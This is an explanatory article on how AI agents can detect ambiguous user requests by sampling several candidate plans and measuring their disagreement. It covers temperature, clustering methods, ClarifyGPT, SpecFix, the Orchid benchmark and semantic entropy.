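# Using disagreement among an agent's own candidate plans to detect ambiguous goals

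## What disagreement among candidate plans can mean

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, carries out a user's request by calling tools that run commands, query databases, edit files or send messages. Users often leave something out of their requests. A request has an ambiguous goal if it leaves open two or more interpretations that call for different outcomes, and an agent can do real damage by competently carrying out the wrong one. Even short factual questions can be ambiguous. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for example, depends on which country the questioner has in mind. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) cites a count by Min and colleagues that found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries.

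An agent can try to detect an ambiguous goal before acting on it by drafting several complete solutions and comparing them. Each solution is a candidate plan, which may be a program, a database query, an answer or a sequence of actions. If the plans would do different things, the request may allow more than one interpretation, and the agent should ask the user which one they meant. But plans also differ when the request is clear and the model is unreliable at the task. They can also all agree on something the user didn't intend.

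### How an agent draws several plans

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Running the same request ten times therefore gives ten independent samples. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one early difference, such as a 30 in one sample and a 90 in another, can change everything that follows.

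A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. With $z_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $T$ for the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives this formula and traces the technique to work by Ackley and colleagues in 1985. Dividing the logits by $T$ is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is 1. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains, a temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, higher values make it more uniform, lower values sharpen it, and 0 makes the output deterministic.

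Lowering the sampling temperature can greatly reduce disagreement among plans. Suppose the choice of plan depends on one token, for which the model has three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1. The probability of the most likely option rises to 66% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 92% at 0.2, where ten sampled plans will all agree about 43% of the time. At 0 they always agree. The amount of disagreement therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the request, and ten identical plans drawn at a very low temperature are weak evidence that the request was clear.

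Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, found that high temperatures degrade mathematical reasoning, and they traced the loss to wrong tokens drawn at a few sensitive positions. Plans sampled at high temperatures therefore disagree partly because they contain sampling mistakes. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) studies the case where one success among K samples is enough, and reports that mixing temperatures usually brings only modest gains over a single temperature tuned to K. However, a temperature tuned to find one correct answer may not be the best one for exposing a second interpretation. Developers also can't change the temperature on some models. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any request that sets a non-default temperature.

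*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the randomness in a model's output by where it enters: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities, or the procedure that draws from them. Ten samples from one model on one request share the same input and parameters, so they differ only because of the random draws. The samples provide information about the request only through the shape of the token probabilities, which can be spread out for reasons other than ambiguity.

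### Two requests with the same split

In Request A, a user asks an agent to "delete the old log files". Log files are the records that programs write as they run. The agent samples ten plans. Five delete the files over 30 days old, three delete those over 90 days old, and two delete all but the newest. All ten plans are competent. They differ because "old" has no fixed meaning and the user didn't specify one.

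Request B is a clear but hard programming task, with a complete specification and some awkward edge cases. The agent again draws ten plans, of which five are correct, three share one bug, and two share another.

Both requests split five, three, two. Any score that looks only at the sizes of the groups, semantic entropy included (the entropy of the samples' distribution over groups of equal meaning), must assign them the same number. A formula from Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, makes the reason plain. With $q$ for the question, $d$ for a possible interpretation of it and $a$ for an answer,

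$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q).$$

In request A, the spread comes from $P(d \mid q)$: the model considers several interpretations and carries out each of them reliably. In request B, there is one interpretation, and the spread comes from $P(a \mid d)$. Sampling gives the agent an estimate of the left-hand side only. The method relies on the hope that the spread often comes from $P(d \mid q)$. This is fairly reasonable, since a model trained on text in which people used "old" in several ways ought to put some probability on each of them.

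Confidence scores that a model states in words have the same problem. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that a shopping agent may state low confidence because many similar products fit the request, or because the user typed "find me a shirt" without giving a colour or size. The agent should choose cautiously in the first case and ask for the missing details in the second.

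### Four cases, two of them misleading

A goal can be clear or ambiguous, and the samples can agree or disagree.

| | The plans agree | The plans disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Usually an easy task, and the agent can act | Request B: errors cause the spread, and a question to the user is wasted |
| Ambiguous goal | Nothing warns the agent, and the shared interpretation may be the wrong one | Request A: open interpretations cause the spread, and a question helps |

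An agent that asks the user whenever its candidate plans differ, and acts whenever they match, does well if the plans differ only when the goal is ambiguous. But plans can also differ when the goal is clear, and the agent then interrupts a user who has nothing to add and whose reply won't fix the bugs in the plans. The rule also fails when the goal is ambiguous but the plans happen to match, because the agent acts without asking.

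The ambiguous goal with matching plans is worse, because the agent acts. Suppose all ten plans for request A had deleted everything over 30 days old, but the user had meant 90. The agent would have deleted the files aged between 31 and 90 days, and the samples would have given no warning. This is consistent misinterpretation, in which nearly all samples reflect the same wrong interpretation.

Candidate plans may often agree even when the goal is ambiguous. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents ask for clarification, analyzes failures on ambiguous terms. In single-turn settings, the most frequent failure was to ignore the ambiguity and write code for one high-probability assumption, for example that to "clean up" a dataset means to drop the rows with missing values. If the assumption does have a high probability, most of ten sampled plans will share it.

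In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. In the category of ambiguous actions, the models got both versions right in 19% to 53% of the pairs, while acting at random would get at most 25%. Most of the errors were on the versions that called for refusing or asking, where accuracy was 37 percentage points lower. Because each model attempted each task once, these results show how readily agents act on an unclear request, but not whether ten samples would have disagreed.

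Neither of the helpful cells is entirely reliable. Ten plans for a clear request can all contain the same bug. The line between clear and ambiguous is also blurred, as Cole and colleagues observe. In their example, "Where is the world cup going to be?" is usually about the host country, but a fan who lives there may want to know the cities. They conclude that ambiguity depends on the interpreter as well as on the question.

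### From committees of classifiers to self-consistency

Using disagreement as a warning is older than language models. In a committee of classifiers, separately trained models label the same input, and the label is doubtful when they disagree. By 2011, Houlsby and colleagues had quantified this by measuring how much the models that fit the training data disagree about a new case. In 2017, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles, which apply the committee approach to neural networks by training the same kind of network several times.

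Almost no one can train a large language model several times, but drawing several samples from one model costs far less and works through an ordinary commercial interface. In 2022 Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a method that has a model write out its reasoning on a problem several times and then selects the most frequent final answer. Ou and colleagues later compared 21 ways of estimating a language model's uncertainty on trivia questions, school mathematics and programming problems, and two measures of agreement among samples gave the best overall results.

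Most of those tasks have one right answer, though, like request B. Voting works on request B because the five correct plans outnumber the three and the two. On request A, the same vote selects 30 days and discards the evidence that the user might have meant something else. To detect an ambiguous goal, an agent has to keep the minority plans and find out why they exist.

Unlike ten samples from one model, the committee was made up of different models, so disagreement among them pointed to gaps in what training had taught them.

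### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians have an established vocabulary for such distinctions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input or the world and is supposed to be irreducible, like the fall of a die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know or cannot do, and more data or computation could in principle reduce it. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the standard way of separating the two. Let $\theta$ stand for one setting of the model's parameters, and suppose that several settings are compatible with the training data. Then

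$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x,\theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x,\theta))\big] + I(y;\theta \mid x),$$

where $H$ is entropy, which grows as probability spreads more evenly over the outcomes. On the left is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the average uncertainty within each model, and the second, the epistemic part, measures how much the models disagree with one another. If one model is certain of "yes" and another, equally plausible, is certain of "no", the average is an even bet with one bit of entropy. Neither model has any uncertainty of its own, so the whole bit is epistemic.

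In these terms, the uncertainty in request A looks aleatoric and the uncertainty in request B looks epistemic. Lin and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous, and retrieving facts or deferring when knowledge is missing. But the formula needs several models. With only one, the disagreement term is always zero, and they warn that all the uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even where it reflects ignorance. Uncertainty about the bugs in request B would be misclassified as noise in the user's wording.

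Kirchhof and colleagues think the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty breaks down once an agent can talk to its user. If the user has only said "delete the old log files", neither the conversation so far nor further training can settle what "old" means, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the agent could ask "older than how many days?", and the reply would settle it, so the same uncertainty is also reducible and therefore epistemic. Drawing on an argument Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen made about engineering models in 2009, they say the label depends on whether someone intends to reduce the uncertainty. It is epistemic as long as the agent is still going to ask, and becomes aleatoric when the agent stops asking.

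Researchers disagree about whether the ambiguity of a question is aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Hou and colleagues (2024) classed it as aleatoric but proposed to reduce it by asking the user. In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) call that a contradiction. They class the same ambiguity as epistemic, arguing that whatever an experiment can reduce is epistemic and that asking a question is an experiment. Measurement offers little help in separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study of image classifiers in which estimates of the two had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice they carried nearly the same information.

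The objection to the labels is sound, but the agent still has the same practical problem. Asking the user what "old" means removes the spread in request A, which testing the plans against the specification can't do. For request B, testing removes the spread and asking the user does not. "Ambiguity" and "instability" are safer terms for this contrast because neither depends on what counts as reducible. Instability here means the variation among samples that remains after the interpretation has been fixed.

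### Measuring how well a detector works

Experiments on this subject often use AUROC, precision and recall. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the detector flags. If 40 of 100 requests are ambiguous, and a detector flags 50 requests of which 30 are ambiguous, its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. These measures are separate from calibration. If a detector is well calibrated, about 70% of the requests it rates 70% likely to be ambiguous will be ambiguous.

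All of these depend on what counts as a positive case. Requests A and B have the same split, so a score based on group sizes rates them equally, and AUROC counts a tie as half a success. On a test set of only such pairs, the score's AUROC for detecting ambiguity would be exactly 0.5, however well it predicted errors elsewhere.

Cole and colleagues drew ten samples per question from PaLM, a Google language model, at a temperature of 0.5 and counted how many matched the model's answer at temperature 0. On a set of ambiguous questions, this count predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.82, against 0.73 for the probability the model assigned to the answer. However, an answer counted as correct if it fitted any interpretation of the question, even one the questioner did not mean. Their best method for predicting which questions were ambiguous was right 58% of the time, compared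 with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

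## How to tell whether two candidate plans differ

To see how ten plans split, an agent needs a rule for treating two plans as the same. Comparing their text doesn't work, because plans that do the same thing can be written very differently. Of the five plans in request A that delete log files over 30 days old, one may be a single shell command and another a twenty-line Python script. Nearly identical text can also hide a real difference, since a script that deletes files over 30 days old may differ by a single character from one that deletes files over 90 days old. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) gives a similar example, in which changing "<" to "≤" can make a correct program wrong while barely changing its embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers.

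Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, divide the usual methods into two parts. With $x$ for the request and $y_i$ for the $i$-th sample,

$$S_{ij} = s(y_i, y_j \mid x), \qquad U = F(S).$$

The function $s$ compares two samples, and $F$ combines all the comparisons into one uncertainty score. Most research has focused on $F$, while $s$ usually comes from software built for another purpose. Hoche and colleagues argue that $s$ is the bottleneck.

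### Mutual entailment between answers

For answers in ordinary language, the usual test is mutual entailment, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar used in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The film opened in London in 2001" entails "The film opened in 2001", but not the reverse, so the two are not equivalent. A classifier trained on labelled pairs of sentences predicts whether one text entails another. In the procedure that *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes, an answer joins an existing cluster if the classifier predicts that it and the cluster's representative entail each other. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.

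The classifier's decisions are not always transitive, although true equivalence is. It may match answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The clusters then depend on the order in which the answers are compared. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged this and found that it seldom caused a noticeable problem.

Plain misjudgements matter more. Hoche and colleagues paired short correct answers with much longer ones, for example "It is Paris." with a full sentence that names Paris as the French capital. The entailment classifier gave such pairs a mean similarity of only 0.29. An embedding model erred the other way, giving a mean similarity of 0.91 to pairs made up of a correct answer and a copy with the key fact changed. Entailment can also merge answers wrongly. In *Anchor and Check* (2026), an audit of 200 pairs merged by a small entailment classifier found that 8% were clearly wrong. On the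 same two sets of trivia questions, the classifier lowered the AUROC of every agreement-based method by 1.1 to 2.6 points compared with simple text matching. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that entailment and embedding clusterings both agreed with human ones on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs.

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that reads each answer together with the question. They trained it to treat two correct answers to a question as equivalent, and a correct and an incorrect answer as different. Using it in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 test settings and raised the mean AUROC from 0.68, for the strongest baseline, to 0.76. But treating all correct answers as equivalent is wrong for an ambiguous question, whose correct answers can have different meanings. For example, the British and American release dates of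 a film may both be correct, but an agent looking for ambiguity has to treat them as different.

### Running programs on the same inputs

Entailment works less well on code. According to *Functional Entropy* (2026), it cannot reliably distinguish Python or Java programs that do different things, although it does better on SQL, the standard database query language, whose syntax is closer to English. Asking a language model whether two programs are functionally equivalent worked better. When the researchers ran the programs to check the resulting clusters, purity (the share of programs that behave like the majority of their cluster) was above 93%.

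An agent can also skip the judge and run the programs itself. The method in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) starts from a few valid inputs and alters them until there are $N$. It then runs every program on all of them. With $u_1$ to $u_N$ for the inputs, the record for a program $p$ is the list

$$\big[\,p(u_1),\ \ldots,\ p(u_N)\,\big].$$

Programs that produce the same outputs on the same set of inputs go into the same cluster. The method doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, so it works on a new request. But the choice of inputs matters a great deal. *Code-MUE* (2026) combines boundary values for each data type, such as zero or an empty list, with typical inputs that a language model writes from the task description.

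Two programs differ if they give different outputs on even one input, so matching outputs on a hundred inputs don't prove that they are equivalent. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Sharma and David, 2025) instead uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that each stand for many possible values. This can cover far more cases, although no algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

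### Comparing queries and final states

An agent can compare database queries without running them. It parses each query into a tree of tables, columns and conditions, removes differences that have no effect, such as the order of the conditions, and compares the trees. This distinguishes "customers who spent over $100" from "customers who spent at least $100" even if nobody in the database spent exactly $100. However, it also distinguishes queries that get the same rows in different ways. Running the queries and comparing their results has the opposite weakness, because it treats "over" and "at least" as the same unless some customer spent exactly $100.

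Plans that take actions may return nothing to compare. The agent can instead run each plan in its own copy of the environment and compare the final states. LHAW, a benchmark of long tasks with missing details, does this. Suppose a test folder holds log files aged 5, 20, 45 and 100 days. The plans for request A that delete everything over 30 days old leave two files, those with a 90-day limit leave three, and those that keep only the newest leave one. Grouping the plans by final state gives one cluster for each of the three interpretations, regardless of which commands the plans used or in what order.

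The agent still has to decide which parts of the state to compare, because timestamps and temporary files differ after almost every run. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing results at a higher level. The method generates several executable models of a business process from one description, simulates them, and compares measures of their performance. It treats an ambiguity as worth fixing only if those measures diverge, and then looks for the decision rule responsible.

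### ClarifyGPT

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used differences in program output to decide when to question the user. Their system handles short Python tasks in five steps:

1. A language model writes some test inputs, including difficult ones. The system makes more by small changes that suit the data type, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
2. The model samples several programs at a temperature of 0.8, and the system runs them all on the same inputs.
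3. If all the outputs match, the system treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs. Any difference marks the request as ambiguous.
4. For an ambiguous request, the system clusters the programs by output and picks one at random from each cluster. The model compares these programs, looks for the cause of the difference, and writes questions for the user.
5. The system adds the questions and answers to the request, and the model writes the final program.

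One task was to write "a function to sort a list of elements", with no order specified. ClarifyGPT asked only whether the order should be ascending or descending. GPT-Engineer, an open-source tool that questions the user about every request, asked five questions. One was which programming language to use, although the request already contained Python code.

Mu and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4 on 427 tasks from MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems. It marked 140 of them as ambiguous and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten recruited programmers answered the questions. Pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single generated program passes all the tests, rose from 70.96% to 80.80%, compared with 73.77% for GPT-Engineer.

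The increase is equivalent to about 42 tasks, but it may overstate the benefit of asking a real user, because the programmers who answered the questions had not written the requests. They worked out their answers from the unit tests that the final programs had to pass, so an answer could help correct a bug as well as resolve an ambiguity. The result also depended on worked examples in the prompts. With simulated users on four benchmarks, GPT-4's average rose from 68.02% to 75.75% with three examples in each prompt, but only to 68.59% with none.

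The third step rests on the explicit assumption that if the sampled programs do different things, the model has interpreted the request in different ways. Request B, with its buggy programs, is a counterexample. Mu and colleagues didn't have the 140 tasks labelled as ambiguous or clear, so the detector's precision is unknown. Requiring every output to match also makes the rule stricter as the number of samples grows. If each program for a clear request has a 5% chance of a bug that the inputs expose, at least one of ten programs will have such a bug about 40% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 64%.

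### SpecFix

SpecFix uses the same kind of clusters to rewrite the request without asking anyone. Jia, Morris and colleagues designed it for programming tasks that include a few examples of inputs and correct outputs (*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*, 2025).

SpecFix samples 20 programs, clusters them by output, and checks how many of the examples each cluster satisfies. It selects the largest cluster that satisfies them all. If none does, a language model tries to repair a program from the largest cluster. The model then receives the selected program and the rejected ones, with their outputs, and makes a small change to the description that should permit the selected program and exclude the others. SpecFix samples 20 programs from the new description and keeps the change if the programs agree more and satisfy more of the examples. It repeats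 this up to three times.

In one task, a function must swap the case of all letters in a message and replace each vowel with the letter two places later in the alphabet. Of 20 programs from the model DeepSeek-V3, 18 did not swap the case of the vowels and failed both examples. The other two handled every letter correctly and passed. A majority vote would have picked a wrong program, but SpecFix selected the correct pair. It then rewrote the instruction as two sentences, the second beginning with "Additionally", and all the programs sampled from the new version were correct. Jia and colleagues also tried an automated form of ClarifyGPT that answers its own questions from the examples. It generated five questions about this task, four of them irrelevant to how the programs differed, and none of the resulting programs was correct.

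Across four models and three benchmarks, SpecFix changed 43.58% of the descriptions. Pass@1 on those rose by 30.9% in relative terms, which raised the score on the full benchmarks by 4.09 percentage points. Descriptions rewritten for one model also improved the results of other models by 10.48% on average, so many of the changes probably fixed real problems in the wording. But on one benchmark, descriptions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini made all three of the other models less accurate.

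Much of the benefit came from the examples. In an earlier version of the work, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), Jia and colleagues tested the two goals separately with GPT-4o on one benchmark. Making the programs agree raised Pass@1 by 0.9%, making them satisfy the examples raised it by 4.2%, and pursuing both raised it by 6.8%. Request A contains no examples, so SpecFix would favour the largest cluster and might rewrite "old" as "over 30 days old". The plans would then agree, but possibly on the wrong interpretation.

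The same experiments give a reason to doubt ClarifyGPT's assumption. The automated form of ClarifyGPT changed between 13% and 36% of the descriptions in the two easier benchmarks, but between 62% and 77% in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems. Competition problems usually have careful specifications, and the models solved fewer than 40% of the ones in LiveCodeBench. Much of the extra disagreement was therefore probably due to difficulty rather than ambiguity.

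### Code written from ambiguous requirements

Researchers need clear and ambiguous versions of the same task to measure how much ambiguity increases disagreement. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Orchid from 1,304 programming tasks. A language model wrote four ambiguous variants of each task: one with a word that has several meanings, one with unclear grammar, one with an unclear phrase and one with a missing detail. People spent over 246 hours checking all 1,312 variants of 328 tasks.

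Yang and colleagues had each model write five programs for every version. They calculated a conflict rate, the share of program pairs whose results differed on at least one test. The table gives these rates in percent for the checked tasks. Half of the tasks come from HumanEval+, a set of short exercises, and half from BigCodeBench, whose tasks use a range of software libraries.

| Model | HumanEval+, clear | HumanEval+, ambiguous | BigCodeBench, clear | BigCodeBench, ambiguous |
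|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 24.0 | 38.6 | 50.1 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7 | 22.1 | 16.9 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 26.2 |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4 | 14.1 | 28.3 | 22.8 | 31.4 |

Ambiguity increased disagreement in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was CodeLlama on BigCodeBench, where the model solved only about 6% of the clear tasks. Disagreement therefore carries information about ambiguity when the task stays the same, but it is much harder to interpret across different tasks. DeepSeek-V3's programs conflicted almost as often on clear BigCodeBench tasks (17.1%) as on ambiguous HumanEval+ tasks (17.5%), so no single threshold would separate those two groups.

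Ambiguous wording also lowered Pass@1 by an average of 7.22 percentage points, and by as much as 32.35 points for GPT-4 on one set of variants. The tests accept only the original interpretation, so a program that correctly implements another one fails. Asking the models directly whether a requirement was ambiguous worked poorly, with precision around 50%. A model would get about the same precision by flagging every requirement in a test with equal numbers of clear and ambiguous ones. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have quite different rates.

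### Inputs that miss the difference

One Orchid task asks for a function to "remove duplicate occurrences" from a list. One program deletes every number that appears more than once, and another keeps the first copy of each number. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the first returns 1, 3, 5 and the second returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Both programs return a list without repeats unchanged, so an agent that tested only such lists would put them in one cluster and miss the ambiguity.

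Finding an input that separates two interpretations can be hard. In another task, one program returns the distinct elements of a list in sorted order, and the other returns them in no guaranteed order. Yang and colleagues give the list 4, 3, 3, 1, 2, 5, 1 as an input that separates them. But in the standard version of Python, the second program also happens to return these numbers in ascending order, so the outputs match. The list 1, 8 separates the programs because the second one returns 8, 1.

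A small set of inputs can miss a lot, as the results of Mu and colleagues suggest. GPT-4 solved 70.96% of the MBPP tasks when each had about three tests, but only 51.52% of the same tasks when each had about a hundred. Those tests check correctness, but a small set of inputs chosen to compare programs can also miss differences between them. A model that writes both the programs and the inputs may overlook the same possibilities in both.

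Testing the programs on more inputs doesn't help with requirements that never affect the output. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on running time as an example of a detail that a request may omit, but a fast program and a very slow one can return identical results. Mu and colleagues note that ClarifyGPT is unsuitable for tasks with complex inputs, such as images or files, and may not work well for programs that return no value.

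### Differences that don't matter

Exact comparison can also find differences that don't matter. Two programs may return the same numbers in different containers, or round a result to different numbers of decimal places. The agent can convert outputs to a common form first, but it then has to decide which differences to ignore. For example, the order of the results matters if the user asked for a sorted list, but not if the user only wants to know which customers have unpaid bills.

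Candidate plans can differ in ways that don't justify asking the user a question. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) studies answers that differ in meaning but are all adequate. Definitions of ambiguity disagree on whether such differences count. For Yang and colleagues, a requirement is ambiguous if two plausible interpretations give different outputs for at least one input. Wu and colleagues call a problem ambiguous if some program satisfies the stated requirements but isn't one the user wants. Under their definition, two programs can behave differently without making the request ambiguous, as long as the user would accept either. But the agent can't observe what the user would accept, and clustering the programs doesn't reveal it.

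The agent can restrict the comparison to situations in which the plan will run. If it is going to delete the old log files once, the best test is a copy of the user's folder. Suppose the folder contains one file aged 5 days and one aged 200. All ten plans delete the older file and keep the newer one, so the agent doesn't need to ask what "old" means. If the user wants a script that runs every night, the folder's current contents are a poor test, because the folder will eventually contain a file 60 days old, which some of the plans would delete and others would keep.

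## How to measure the spread of the plans

After sorting its ten plans into clusters, an agent has to turn the cluster sizes into a single number so that it can compare requests or set a threshold for asking the user. With only ten plans, that number is a rough estimate.

### Agreement share and semantic entropy

The simplest score is the agreement share, the share of samples in the largest cluster. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, defines it for $k$ runs of an agent as

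$$\hat{s}_k = \frac{\max_c n_c}{k},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of runs that fall into cluster $c$. Requests A and B both have an agreement share of 0.5. Classifiers have a close equivalent. As Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, subtracting the highest class probability from 1 gives a simple measure of a classifier's uncertainty.

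The agreement share ignores how the samples outside the largest cluster divide. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, takes every cluster into account. With $P(c \mid x)$ for the probability that a sample falls into cluster $c$,

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The score is 0 if all the samples agree, and for ten samples it can't exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30, which it reaches when no two agree. For a split of five, three and two, it is

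$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}.$$

Requests A and B both have this score. It equals the entropy of about 2.8 equally likely clusters, since $e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$.

Agreement share and semantic entropy can rank requests differently. If ten plans split evenly between two interpretations, the agreement share is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If five plans match and the other five are all different, the agreement share is still 0.5, but the entropy is 1.50 nats. The even split is probably the better reason to question the user, because two well-supported interpretations are easy to put into a question, while five one-off plans look more like mistakes. Semantic entropy nevertheless gives the second case the higher score.

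### A test for invented answers

Semantic entropy became widely known as a way to detect invented answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, computed it in four steps:

1. The model answers a question ten times at a temperature of 1, and the system records the probability of every token.
2. The system clusters the answers by mutual entailment.
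3. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. It computes the entropy of the rescaled totals.

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. In request A, a twenty-line script would get almost no weight compared with a one-line command that does the same job. So Farquhar and colleagues used the average log-probability per token, a correction that they say has little theoretical justification. They also tested a discrete variant, which uses only the share of samples in each cluster, as in the calculation for requests A and B. It performed about as well, and it works with models whose token probabilities aren't available.

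The test of semantic entropy covered six models and five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and school mathematics. Each model gave one more answer to each question at a temperature of 0.1, and this answer was checked against a reference answer. Semantic entropy predicted which of these answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

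The 0.790 measures how well the score detects errors. Farquhar and colleagues were looking for confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning another random draw might give a different one. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The question is clear, so this case is like request B. The researchers did not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty or test whether the score could pick out unclear questions.

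Long outputs need to be split into parts before their spread is measured. When Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, resampled sentences often differed only because they covered different facts, such as family in one and profession in another. They therefore split each biography into separate claims, turned each claim into questions, and measured the entropy of the answers. An agent could treat a long plan similarly, scoring the choice of age limit separately from the choice of which folders to search.

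### Partial similarity between plans

Semantic entropy treats any two clusters as equally different. A plan that deletes files over 30 days old is as far from one with a 31-day limit as from one that empties the folder. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, use degrees of similarity instead. Their method puts the similarity of every pair of samples into a matrix $K$, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and calculates

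$$KLE(x) = -\operatorname{Tr}[K \ln K] = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K$. The matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. Since they also add up to 1, the formula can treat them like the probabilities of clusters. If similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters, the eigenvalues are the cluster shares and the result is ordinary semantic entropy.

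For request A, one possible measure of similarity is the share of files that two plans treat alike. In the test folder with files aged 5, 20, 45 and 100 days, the plans with a 30-day limit and those with a 90-day limit differ only on the 45-day-old file, so their similarity is 0.75. The plans that keep only the newest file have a similarity of 0.75 to the 30-day plans and 0.5 to the 90-day plans. With these values, kernel language entropy is about 0.58 nats, compared with 1.03 for semantic entropy. It is lower because the plans have much in common, but the 45-day-old file may be the only one the user cares about.

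Nikitin and colleagues measured similarity with an entailment classifier and tested the score on 12 models and five sets of questions, where it beat semantic entropy in most of the 60 combinations. For Llama 2 70B, AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 on trivia and from 0.62 to 0.76 on school mathematics, while for Falcon 40B it fell from 0.78 to 0.76 on a set of Google queries. These figures again measure the detection of wrong answers, and Nikitin and colleagues call for careful evaluation before anyone applies the method to code. With graded similarity, requests A and B can get different scores, but the difference would show how far apart the outcomes are, not why the plans differ.

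Some answers differ only in how specific they are. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, some samples gave the full launch date of a television service, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The classifier put them in separate clusters, which raised the entropy even though the answers didn't conflict. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, add the probability of a general answer to every more specific answer that implies it, and compute the entropy over the specific ones. They then raise the score if those answers contradict each other. Their method improved AUROC by up to 7.1% over semantic entropy. For an agent, however, a vague plan and a specific one may not be interchangeable, because the vague plan leaves a choice that someone will have to make.

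### How many samples the agent needs

An interpretation can be missing from the clusters by chance. If the model adopts it with probability $p$ in each sample, $n$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The table gives this probability for three and ten samples, and the number of samples needed to see the interpretation at least once with 95% probability.

| Probability of the interpretation | Missed by 3 samples | Missed by 10 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
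|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34% | 3% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 0.05 | 86% | 60% | 59 |

If an interpretation has a 10% probability, ten samples will therefore miss it about one time in three. The same formula limits what an agent can conclude when all ten plans agree. If the other interpretations had a combined probability of 26%, ten samples would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Agreement among all ten plans therefore rules out a common alternative, but not one that the model would adopt in a fifth of its attempts.

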